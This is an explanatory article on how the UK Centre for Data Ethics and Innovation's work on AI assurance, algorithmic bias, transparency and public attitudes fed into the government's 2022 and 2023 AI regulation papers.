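# How the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation influenced the UK's AI regulation white paper

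## The CDEI and the two policy papers

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the UK government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and artificial intelligence. It began in November 2018 inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. The government renamed it in February 2024 and split it up in January 2025.

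During those years ministers also worked out how Britain should regulate AI. They proposed a scheme in a policy paper in July 2022, then put fuller proposals out for consultation in a white paper, a formal statement of intended policy, on 29 March 2023. The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI), a policy unit separate from the CDEI, was responsible for both papers. The CDEI had by then published work on many of the same subjects, including bias, transparency and the auditing of AI systems, but it is less clear how much of that work reached the two papers.

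### Origin and remit

The Chancellor announced the centre in the Autumn 2017 Budget, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted in *The UK Government's Response to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). A public consultation in the summer of 2018 drew more than 100 responses. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the founding document, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), on 20 November. In it, the department held that existing law already provided the essential foundations for dealing with data and AI, but that the government needed a lasting ability to notice where clearer guidelines or new regulation were required.

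The CDEI's terms of reference gave it three tasks. The first was to analyse risks and opportunities, which included reviewing the existing regulatory framework for gaps, looking out for new technologies and finding out what the public thought. The second was to identify best practice with industry and public services. The third was to advise on action, by publishing recommendations to the government on policy and legislation and by giving regulators expert support. The themes the department proposed for the centre's work included fairness, transparency and liability. The 2018 Budget had already assigned it two studies, one on how people are targeted online and the other on bias in algorithmic decisions.

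Most respondents to the consultation did not want another regulator, and the CDEI never became one. Formally it was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister. Its budget was also modest. The first chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that the centre had £2.5 million for the next 12 months. Some accounts date the centre from 2019 because of its launch event at No 11 Downing Street that March, which Taylor (2021) recalled in *Reflections from Roger Taylor*.

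The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport meant this arrangement to be temporary. It promised to give the CDEI a statutory footing, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament, after a trial phase, and called this the most effective way to secure the centre's long-term credibility. Some respondents had suggested that a statutory centre should have the power to request information. Without that footing, the CDEI had no legal powers of its own and worked by persuasion. Its advice carried some weight because the government had promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months and the Secretary of State was to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament.

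### The change of role in September 2021

The CDEI never received its planned statutory footing. On 10 September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), that the centre would now have "the primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy". In practice this meant working with particular organisations to turn ideas such as transparency and accountability into procedures they could use. Whittingdale judged that the centre's existing status as an expert committee was adequate for this work and dropped the plan for legislation "at this time". The centre would also stop reporting to Parliament separately from DCMS.

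The centre's leadership presented the change as a natural next step. In 2018, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), the task had been to develop the right principles and frameworks, and the task now was to get organisations to live by them. The same post listed three areas of work:

- responsible sharing and use of data;
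- an "ecosystem" for AI assurance, the business of checking and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy;
- data and AI projects in the public sector, including a transparency standard for the algorithms that public bodies use.

Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence were among its partners.

The new role came with a refreshed advisory board. Under terms of reference from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021), the Secretary of State appointed the board's members, who contributed expertise to individual projects. The board did not control the centre's budget or have final sign-off on its publications.

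The Office for AI issued its first regulatory proposals ten months after Whittingdale's statement, when the CDEI's main job was to put policy into practice. The CDEI had carried out its larger policy reviews, on online targeting and algorithmic bias, before this change.

### Who was responsible for the papers

When the CDEI began, the Office for AI was a joint unit of DCMS and the business department. Its mission was to promote the responsible uptake of AI, and it was also secretariat to the AI Council, a committee of outside experts. The Office's 2021 National AI Strategy committed the government to a national position on governing and regulating AI. In *AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology traced both later papers to that commitment.

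The first paper was the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), dated 18 July. The ministerial statement that launched it, UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), called the approach "emerging" and promised a full white paper later that year. The white paper was delayed until the following March, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Both papers carried a Secretary of State's name and directed replies to the Office for AI. The 2022 paper mentions the CDEI as a separate body with its own programme on assurance.

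### Six principles, then five

Both papers propose regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. For the same reason, both papers describe AI by two characteristics instead of giving it a fixed legal definition. AI is adaptive, meaning it learns from data in ways that can make its logic hard to explain, and autonomous, meaning it can act without continuing human control, which makes responsibility hard to assign.

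A set of general principles for every sector unifies the scheme. Both papers base these on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. There were six general principles in 2022 and five in 2023.

| Principle in 2023 | What it asks for | Counterpart in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI systems work safely, securely and reliably throughout their life cycle, with continual management of risks | Two principles: ensure that AI is used safely; ensure that it is technically secure and functions as designed |
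| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Relevant people can learn how, when and why an organisation uses AI, and can understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk | Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable |
| Fairness | AI systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | Embed considerations of fairness into AI |
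| Accountability and governance | Effective oversight of the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability | Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance |
| Contestability and redress | People can, where appropriate, contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm | Clarify routes to redress or contestability |

The number of principles fell because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology merged safety with security, which it said overlapped heavily. Other changes affected the substance of the principles. The 2022 principle on responsibility stated that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable person or company. In the 2023 version, the department called instead for clear lines of accountability, and elsewhere in the white paper it said it was too soon to make decisions about liability. The 2022 text on transparency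 also said that regulators might ban unexplainable decisions altogether in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal, where people have a right to challenge the logic of an accusation. The 2023 principle has no such passage.

The fairness principle, by contrast, became more specific. In 2022 the government left regulators to define fairness almost entirely themselves. In 2023 it still expected each regulator to describe fairness for its own field, but it added a general definition and listed laws they should take into account, including the Equality Act 2010, the Human Rights Act 1998 and data protection law.

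### Existing regulators and a possible duty

Both papers propose that existing regulators of particular sectors or areas of law, rather than a new AI regulator, apply principles issued by the government. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, would apply them to personal data, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would apply them to medical devices. Each regulator would decide which principles mattered in its field, publish guidance on how to comply, and use its existing powers to enforce compliance.

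The white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants and may disadvantage groups that employers have rarely hired. The Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the inspectorate for employment agencies all have an interest in such a firm, and under the scheme the government would encourage them to write joint guidance. The guidance might cover what the firm should disclose, how to detect and reduce bias, and how a rejected applicant could challenge the result.

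Regulators' legal powers limit how effective such guidance can be. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport pointed out in 2022 that the Information Commissioner's Office can fine those who break data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot issue fines for breaches of equality law. According to a footnote in the white paper, a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its existing remit could also face a legal challenge.

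The principles would initially have no legal force. In 2022 the government argued that a non-statutory footing would let it adjust the scheme as the technology changed, though it did not rule out legislation. By 2023 it had heard from businesses and regulators who doubted that this would be enough, and some regulators feared that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the non-statutory start but expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, after an initial period and "when parliamentary time allows".

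Such a duty would require a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still conclude that one of them called for no action in its sector. The department also reserved the right to drop the idea if monitoring showed that the scheme worked without it. The initial framework would create no new legal obligations for companies that build or use AI, and no new rights or routes to redress for people harmed by AI.

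### The central functions

The white paper's largest addition to the 2022 paper concerns the government's own role. The 2022 paper relied mostly on cooperation among regulators, especially through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four that includes the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. It left open whether the scheme needed anything more. A ten-week call for views then brought more than 130 responses, and officials met 39 stakeholders. Respondents broadly supported regulation by existing bodies, but many wanted stronger central coordination. They described expensive confusion where no regulator was clearly responsible for a problem, and some proposed a new coordinating body.

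In reply the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out a group of central support functions. The government would:

- monitor and evaluate the framework as a whole;
- help regulators to apply the principles consistently;
- keep a register of AI risks across the economy;
- scan the horizon for new trends;
- help innovators through the rules, including with a "sandbox" in which several regulators jointly advise firms on new products;
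- inform businesses and the public;
- keep the framework compatible with those of other countries.

The government would carry out these functions at first and might later move them to a more independent body. In a consultation that ran until 21 June 2023, it asked whether any existing organisation should take on some of them.

### Evidence of influence

Evidence that the CDEI's work shaped this framework varies in strength. The strongest is a government statement that CDEI work informed its policy, such as the white paper's footnote on the CDEI's research into public expectations of AI governance: "This engagement has informed our policy development." A citation is weaker, because officials may cite a study to support a decision they had already made. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited the CDEI's *AI Barometer*, a review of AI's opportunities and risks, for the point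 that some uses of AI could harm people physically. A resemblance without a citation is the weakest evidence, because the idea may have come from elsewhere. For instance, the horizon scanning in the white paper's central functions matches a task in the CDEI's 2018 terms of reference, but the white paper does not credit the CDEI for it.

Even a direct acknowledgement may overstate the CDEI's influence, because a government consulting on its plans has reason to show that it has listened. Some influence may also be missing from the published record, because the CDEI's staff were civil servants in the department that issued the 2022 paper, and advice between colleagues would not necessarily be cited.

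## AI assurance: from the 2021 roadmap to the white paper

The CDEI's influence on the white paper is most clearly documented in its work on AI assurance. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government committed to publishing a CDEI plan for a British assurance industry. The CDEI published the plan that December, and in March 2023 the government made assurance one of the two subjects of Part 4 of the white paper.

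### The problem and the techniques

In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the CDEI argued that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI. Organisations hesitated to buy systems they could not check. In one CDEI survey, over a fifth of the organisations that planned to introduce AI but did not yet use it named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier.

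The CDEI wanted people's trust in an AI system to depend on whether the system was trustworthy. A longer version of the roadmap distinguished trust, which people may place in a bad system, from trustworthiness, which a good system may have without anyone knowing it. Misplaced trust leads to harm, while unjustified mistrust leaves useful technology unused. To avoid both, someone has to gather reliable evidence about a system, which the CDEI called the information problem. They then have to explain that evidence to people who cannot check it themselves, which it called the communication problem.

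The CDEI based its model of AI assurance on financial audit. An accountant's assurance work involves three parties: the one responsible for the accounts, the practitioner who checks them and the user who relies on the result. It also needs a subject that the practitioner can measure, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a conclusion. For AI, the three parties might be a developer, an auditor and an executive deciding whether to buy.

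The table below lists eight assurance techniques in the order the CDEI arranged them in a diagram. Those at the top suit ambiguous or unknown matters, such as a system's effects on society, and those at the bottom suit matters that an assessor can measure with near certainty. The last column shows which techniques the government listed as examples in Part 4 of the white paper.

| Technique | What it involves | Listed in Part 4 |
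|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipating effects on equality, human rights, data protection or other outcomes | Yes |
| Impact evaluation | Studying such effects after the system is in use | No |
| Bias audit | Examining input data and results for unfair bias | As "audit" |
| Compliance audit | Reviewing whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law | As "audit" |
| Certification | An independent body attests that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | No |
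| Conformity assessment | Testing, inspecting or certifying a product before it reaches the market | No |
| Performance testing | Measuring a system against set quantitative requirements | Yes |
| Formal verification | Proving mathematically that a system satisfies a requirement | Yes |

Each technique has limits. The CDEI noted that formal verification cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair, because fairness is too ambiguous to prove. Performance testing can show that software meets its specification but not that the specification was right, and most software accidents trace back to flawed requirements.

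### Supply, demand and six priorities

The CDEI expected companies that build, buy and use AI to create the demand for assurance. Some would check their own systems, but a company has an interest in the result, so its customers would often want an independent opinion. A market of auditors, certifiers and specialist start-ups would provide one. The precedent was cyber security, which in 2019 provided 43,000 full-time jobs and added almost £4 billion to the British economy. The CDEI wanted Britain to have a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026.

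It named six priorities:

- **Demand:** organisations should learn which AI risks they are accountable for and ask for evidence about them.
- **Market:** government, regulators and companies should encourage a range of services and fill gaps in skills.
- **Standards:** standards bodies should agree on good management practice and on common ways to measure risks such as bias.
- **Professionalisation:** existing professional and accreditation bodies should work out how to "check the checkers".
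- **Regulation:** regulators should turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an assessor can test.
- **Independent research:** companies should open their systems to outside researchers, as many already do with people who look for security flaws.

The CDEI could not compel anyone to act on this list, but it promised a practical guide, a forum on accreditation, advice to policy teams and regulators, and assurance work within its existing projects with police forces, defence organisations and councils.

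### A recruitment tool as an example

Suppose a developer builds software that scores job applicants and, before launching it, hires an auditor to look for bias. The auditor examines the training data and compares the scores of groups such as men and women. An employer reads the auditor's report before deciding whether to buy the software. If it does, it keeps checking how the software performs on real applicants and tells them enough about it to exercise their rights. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission set out in advance what evidence they expect, and can use their own powers if something goes wrong.

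In 2021 an audit of an AI system for bias could fail at almost every step. The developer might refuse access to its model for fear of losing trade secrets. The auditor would need data on sex or ethnicity, which good privacy practice discourages companies from collecting. Researchers had proposed many measures of bias but had agreed on none. The CDEI said that without common standards an AI "audit" was closer to advice, because it depended heavily on the auditor's judgement. A developer could also commission only the checks that would help its reputation, which the CDEI called "ethics washing".

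In *Industry temperature check* (2022), the CDEI found that recruitment organisations often had little AI expertise and might assume that the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many participants did not know that they might have to monitor AI software after buying it.

### The government's plans before the white paper

Ministers had already decided to use assurance when the roadmap appeared. In its foreword, Chris Philp, the technology minister, promised that the coming white paper would "highlight the role of assurance" as a market-based way of managing AI risks and as a complement to regulation. The CDEI said it was supporting the Office for AI on the white paper, and its work programme included advice on what assurance could contribute. This is direct evidence that the CDEI was involved while the white paper was being drafted. But because ministers had already made their decision,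 the CDEI's influence is more likely to show in the white paper's details.

In the 2022 policy paper, published between the roadmap and the white paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport described assurance as an important complement to its regulatory approach. It credited the CDEI with highlighting the need for assurance and named the roadmap. This passage is part of a survey of work already under way, before the department's own proposals.

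### The industry study of December 2022

During 2022 the CDEI asked companies what kept them from using assurance. It drew on two ministerial roundtables, one with AI developers and one with assurance providers, and on a symposium with techUK, the technology industry's trade association. It also interviewed companies and ran an online survey with 41 respondents. The study focused on recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles.

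The government influenced the CDEI's choice of method. In a blog post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), the CDEI explained that it had studied separate sectors to match the context-based approach in the government's policy paper. The main risks also differed by sector: discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and danger to life on the roads.

Survey respondents chose the three most pressing barriers in their sector. The CDEI ranked the answers, some of which are shown here:

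| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| No way to gain recognition for assurance work | Not identified | Low | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |

The survey had so few respondents that its rankings are only rough indications. The CDEI warned that a barrier missing from the recruitment column may still exist, and it discussed regulatory uncertainty as a key barrier in that sector even though the survey had not identified it.

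In the interviews and at the events, participants named compliance with regulation as a key reason to pay for assurance, yet many hesitated to invest in techniques that future rules might make irrelevant. The government's planned framework would impose no new legal duties on companies, at least initially, so it would provide little of this incentive. Companies also wanted certification or accreditation for assurance providers, because they doubted that outside services were consistent and robust.

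Participants also asked for practical examples and an explanation of how each technique related to the government's principles. The CDEI announced that it would publish a portfolio of case studies in spring 2023.

### What Part 4 adopted

In Part 4 of the white paper, the UK government cited the roadmap as part of its existing work to support assurance. It followed the CDEI's argument closely, in places using the same words. Both texts have a sentence that begins "To assure AI systems effectively" and calls for a "toolbox". The CDEI and the government also both predicted that companies would not meet all their assurance needs in-house and would turn to a market in which Britain could lead the world. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government wrote that assurance could build "justified trust", the CDEI's phrase for trust that a system deserves, in AI supply chains.

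In the white paper, the government also promised to launch a Portfolio of AI assurance techniques in spring 2023. This was the collection of case studies that the CDEI had announced in December, so the commitment came from the CDEI's own programme. Part 4 does not name the CDEI, and a footnote attributes the roadmap to "DSIT (formerly DCMS)".

The evidence on technical standards is weaker. The government wanted regulators to start by encouraging general standards for managing AI, then add standards on issues such as bias, and finally standards for particular sectors. For example, it suggested that the Equality and Human Rights Commission could promote bias standards to providers of software that scores job candidates. The CDEI had likewise put management standards first and asked for common measures of bias. But international bodies were already developing standards of both kinds, and the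 government may have drawn on their work directly.

The white paper described assurance and technical standards as important tools for managing foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The roadmap had not emphasised this use of assurance. A few companies supply foundation models, and many more businesses build on them. The UK government thought it premature to regulate these models specifically.

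Part 4 contains the CDEI's case for an assurance market but few of the measures that would make the market reliable. The government did not discuss how to accredit auditors, build a profession or give independent researchers access to AI systems, and it left out the CDEI's warning about ethics washing. The CDEI had wanted regulators to write requirements that assessors could test, but under Part 4 they would encourage companies to adopt standards instead. In its discussion of regulators' capabilities, the government did admit that many lacked expertise in AI and that some might struggle to work with assurance providers.

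### The Portfolio and the 2024 guidance

The department launched the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* on 7 June 2023, and DSIT's *From principles to practice* (2023) linked it to the white paper. Officials matched each technique in the Portfolio to the white paper's principles, as participants in the industry study had wanted. The Portfolio later grew to 72 examples, according to Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon. Companies submitted the examples themselves and the government did not endorse them, so a technique's inclusion did not prove its quality.

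On 13 February 2024 the CDEI, newly renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, published the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, a guide for organisations. The unit's *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024) presented it as support for delivering the white paper. In the guide, officials explained that the white paper's principles describe "what" AI systems must achieve and that assurance and standards help organisations work out "how".

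### A market without a profession

DSIT continued the programme after the unit was split up in January 2025. It had first studied the assurance market in November 2024. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and forecast that it would grow to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. The sector employed an estimated 12,500 people. DSIT counted more than 524 companies operating in the market but only an estimated 161 assurance firms based in the UK. Relative to the size of the economy, the UK market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

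The CDEI had therefore been right to expect an industry, but the department conceded in 2025 that the quality of the industry's services was "currently unclear". It cited a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. This is a serious objection to relying on assurance, because a misleading check can be worse than none. The CDEI had similarly warned in 2021 that certifying a system without an agreed standard could create false confidence. It added that even mature assurance systems fail, as when Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests and when credit rating agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis.

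Standards had partly improved by 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, was still a draft when the CDEI prioritised such standards. After the new roadmap was published, the national accreditation body, UKAS, reported progress on accrediting the organisations that certify companies against the standard. But the certificate covers a company's procedures, and a well-managed company can still sell a biased recruitment tool. The UK government considered certifying the processes that assessors use, such as bias audits, but decided that the market was not yet mature enough. Best practice was still emerging, and a certificate might imply agreement that did not exist.

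Auditors also still struggled to get the information they needed. In 2025 the department reported that companies withheld it for commercial reasons, failed to keep it in usable form or feared that sharing too much would compromise security. It proposed to map what different kinds of assessors need and then develop best-practice guidelines. This would leave access largely to negotiation between a company and its auditor. One technical solution was a secure environment in which outsiders can test a model without taking it away. The government's AI Security Institute had piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy tools.

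Progress was slowest on qualifications. In 2021 the CDEI thought it too early to choose a way of accrediting assessors, and planned to bring together UKAS, BCS (the Chartered Institute for IT) and the accountants' professional body to find one. Four years later, the department found that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, showed that firms were training their own auditors because suitable courses were expensive or impractical.

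BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examined how to professionalise the industry. The department agreed with this aim but thought it could be premature to set up a regulated professional body at once. It promised a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026.

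The consortium, chaired by BCS, started work in June 2026. techUK reported growing demand from investors, insurers and procurement teams in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), which suggests that commercial pressure can create some demand without a legal duty. techUK has reasons to be optimistic about the market, as a partner in the consortium and the industry's representative, but it acknowledged that the field had no agreed skills framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. The CDEI had hoped to see a thriving and effective ecosystem within five years, and six months of that period remained.

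## Bias, transparency and public attitudes: what reached the principles

The CDEI had worked on fairness and transparency for years before the government made them principles of AI regulation, but officials credited this work less clearly than its assurance roadmap. Neither policy paper cites the CDEI's review of algorithmic bias. Officials did acknowledge its research with the public, but that research tested principles the Office for AI had already defined.

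### The bias review

The 2018 Budget assigned the CDEI a study of algorithmic bias. The CDEI released a summary of the field in July 2019 and later an interim report. The pandemic delayed the final report, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, until 27 November 2020. It covers significant decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI chose these sectors because they had a history of bias and were increasingly using algorithms, according to *CDEI publishes final report on bias and algorithms*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

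The CDEI drew on outside specialists as well as its own sector studies. The AI company Faculty won a tender to write a technical report on ways of reducing bias, as it described in *The CDEI algorithmic bias report is a significant step forward* (2020). The CDEI also polled the public before and after August 2020, when an algorithm used to set school exam grades caused a national controversy. Awareness that organisations use algorithms to support decisions about people rose from 57% to 62%. Among those who were aware, the share who objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping with such decisions rose from 19% to 23%. The CDEI did not regard this as a major change in attitudes.

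Algorithms often reproduce the biases of the people whose past decisions they learn from, and the CDEI thought this was perhaps the largest cause of algorithmic bias. But it found no clear evidence that algorithms are more biased than the human decisions they replace. It therefore wanted organisations to examine the whole process by which they reach a decision, including what people do with an algorithm's output. Its findings and recommendations differed by sector:

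| Sector | What the CDEI found | Recommendation for the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Rapid growth in algorithmic tools; good data on outcomes, but no consistent understanding of how to use the tools fairly | The Equality and Human Rights Commission should update its guidance on equality law; the Information Commissioner's Office should find out why employers apply its guidance inconsistently |
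| Financial services | Long experience with data; firms wanted to test for bias but disagreed about how | None; the Financial Conduct Authority was already showing leadership |
| Policing | Very few tools in use; many overlapping bodies and none fully in charge | The Home Office should define who is responsible for data analytics |
| Local government | Growing use, often with poor data; high error rates possible for small minority groups | The government should write national guidance for councils that buy or build such tools |

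The CDEI also warned that no formula can establish that an algorithm is fair, because definitions of fairness often contradict one another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. An employer that shortlists half of the qualified people in each group will pick 30 men and 20 women. If it instead picks 25 qualified people from each group, a qualified woman has a much better chance than a qualified man. The employer has to choose between these two kinds of equality, and the CDEI did not want data scientists to make such choices alone.

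In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), one of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of its conclusions but said the report "does not go far enough". The adviser blamed terms of reference that centred on the word "bias", which people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The article's title called instead for stopping "the amplification of historic inequalities".

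### Fairness in the white paper

The CDEI wrote in its review that some principles apply everywhere but that each sector must settle the details of its own standards. The government took a similar approach to fairness in the white paper, combining a general definition with descriptions by each regulator. Both the review and the white paper's fairness principle relied on existing law.

The closest match is in recruitment, where the CDEI had wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office to improve their guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave both regulators a part in the joint guidance it described for a fictional recruitment firm.

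The white paper's other fairness example is further from the CDEI's work, which in finance had concentrated on credit scoring by banks. A fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, wants to set premiums with an algorithm but delays its launch because it cannot work out which rules apply. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law could all be relevant. Under the new framework, several regulators would issue joint guidance and might supply template risk assessments. The example is as much about the problems caused by legal uncertainty as about discrimination.

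The government also touched on a problem that had concerned the CDEI throughout its review. A lender that removes ethnicity from its data might still disadvantage an ethnic group, because postcodes or spending habits can act as a proxy. To detect this, the lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal information. The CDEI found that financial firms had mixed views on collecting such data, and it called for safe ways to access data to test for bias. *CDEI publishes review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, by Slaughter and May, a law firm that contributed to the review, listed the active use of data to find and reduce bias among the key findings.

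In the white paper, the government accepted that it may be difficult to assess an algorithm's fairness without sensitive data. It used this as an example of two principles in conflict and told regulators to use their judgement, but it did not propose a way to provide the data. The point may not have come from the CDEI, because respondents to the 2022 paper had raised the same conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy. They wanted a central body to help regulators resolve it.

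Neither policy paper cites the bias review, so these similarities do not show that it influenced them. The white paper is also narrower in scope, covering only adaptive and autonomous systems, whereas the CDEI wanted to change how organisations make life-changing decisions with data, whether they use complex algorithms or traditional methods. A council's use of a simple fixed formula to rank families could raise every concern in the bias review and still fall outside the white paper's framework.

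### Transparency and the ATRS

The review's boldest proposal was a "mandatory transparency obligation" on public bodies that use algorithms in decisions affecting people's lives. The CDEI proposed this because people can often leave a bank or an employer they distrust but cannot choose another state. Global Government Forum's *UK review urges mandatory transparency on use of algorithms in public sector* (2020) listed what the CDEI wanted these bodies to publish: how they decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how they used it and what they did to ensure fair treatment.

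The government responded with a standard form, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The CDEI developed it with the Central Digital and Data Office, then the unit responsible for digital government, and the Office published the first version in November 2021. To find out what the form should contain, the two bodies commissioned the study *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) from the research company BritainThinks. Its small group of participants discussed the subject over several weeks. Most knew little about the state's use of algorithms at the start. They wanted full information to be available, with a simple version for ordinary readers and more detail for experts and journalists.

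An ATRS record follows that division. It begins with a short, plain-language explanation of what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and whom to contact. A longer second part names the tool's owner and supplier and describes its data, its role in the decision, the human oversight, the risks and how the organisation reduces them. A resident could learn from the first part that a council scores housing applications by algorithm, and a researcher could use the second to ask whether the training data were suitable.

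The CDEI got less credit for this work than it might have expected. In the 2022 policy paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport attributed the standard to the Central Digital and Data Office alone, and the white paper does not name the standard. The white paper does cite the CDEI's BritainThinks study as evidence that transparency can increase public trust. However, the study asked people what they would want to know and did not measure whether they trusted public bodies more once that information was published.

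The transparency principle has other acknowledged sources. The government adapted its definition of explainability from a technical standard for autonomous systems by the engineers' association IEEE, and chose the word to match the OECD's usage. Its suggestions for regulators include asking companies to disclose an AI system's purpose, data, logic and accountable parties. The government's list overlaps with the CDEI's, but it had already appeared in nearly the same form in 2022 and omits the steps taken to ensure fair treatment. The government's consultation also asked whether requiring disclosure of AI use would improve transparency, so it had not yet decided whether to impose such a requirement.

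The ATRS began as a voluntary pilot, and public bodies published few records. In February 2024, when the government responded to the white paper consultation, it made the standard mandatory for central government departments. The requirement applies to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that deal directly with the public. It came more than three years after the bias review and was narrower than the CDEI's proposal. It rested on government policy instead of law and did not initially bind police forces or councils, two of the four sectors in the review.

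Compliance was slow even among departments. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by January, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

### Public expectations of AI governance

The CDEI's most direct contribution to the principles was a study of what the public expected from AI governance. BritainThinks carried out the qualitative research in March 2022 and reported in April. According to BritainThinks' *AI Governance* (2022), the research was meant to help develop the white paper. The CDEI (2023) published the results on 29 March 2023, the same day as the white paper, and said they had helped inform it.

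The study had three stages because few members of the public knew much about AI. Its 41 participants, from across the UK, met in seven online focus groups, spent a week on individual activities and then returned to the groups to explain their answers. They considered AI in five settings: recruitment, a mental health chatbot, tax fraud detection, music streaming and the waiting list for organ transplants. A separate poll of 4,120 UK adults covered six uses, including three that the groups did not discuss: police facial recognition, shopping suggestions and news recommendations.

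In each setting, BritainThinks asked about three principles. For transparency, it asked what information people would expect and where they would look for it. For fairness, it asked which personal characteristics an AI system could fairly use. For accountability, it asked how someone who disagreed with a decision should be able to exercise their rights.

The recruitment case involved a supermarket whose AI system scored applicants' video answers and rejected the lowest scorers without human involvement. Participants wanted the supermarket to tell applicants in advance that a computer would judge them and by what criteria. They divided as follows on what the system could fairly take into account:

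| Information about the applicant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and experience | 38 | 3 |
| Tone of voice and mannerisms | 26 | 15 |
| Interests and hobbies | 25 | 16 |
| Name | 16 | 25 |
| Age | 16 | 25 |
| Gender | 13 | 28 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 33 |
| Accent | 8 | 33 |

The sample is too small to represent national opinion, but participants' reasons are informative. They often cited existing discrimination law when they called the use of a characteristic unfair. Their answers also depended on the setting. Only 13 thought it fair for the recruitment system to use gender, while 30 accepted this for the mental health chatbot. Most accepted the use of tone of voice in recruitment, though participants doubted that AI could interpret it well.

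Throughout the study, participants demanded more transparency and accountability for uses of AI they considered riskier. They saw fairness as a trade-off between how useful a piece of information was and how much it intruded on privacy. By the end, most thought AI's benefits to society would outweigh its risks, but the risks came to mind more easily. Participants found it hard to specify rules for complex systems they had never encountered, and expected the government to develop protections before the public understood the technology in detail.

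These findings support the white paper's approach of applying general principles differently in each context. In the white paper, the government said it had considered the public's expectation of transparency, fairness and accountability when it revised the principles. A footnote credits this research with informing policy, which is the clearest acknowledgement of the CDEI's work in either paper.

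Yet the study could not have been the source of those three principles. BritainThinks tested them "as defined by the Office for AI", so policy officials had selected them before the fieldwork began. The research may have given the government more confidence in its choices or helped it improve the wording. But the white paper does not identify any change that resulted from it, and by then officials also had the responses to the 2022 paper.

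### Privacy and redress

Participants also named privacy as a principle, which was not on the Office for AI's list. Many felt that their devices listened to their conversations and that there were no limits on the data AI could use. The government acknowledged this expectation but did not add privacy as a sixth principle, because it expected companies and regulators to comply with data protection law anyway. That reason is not wholly convincing, because the government made fairness a principle even though equality law already prohibits much unfair discrimination.

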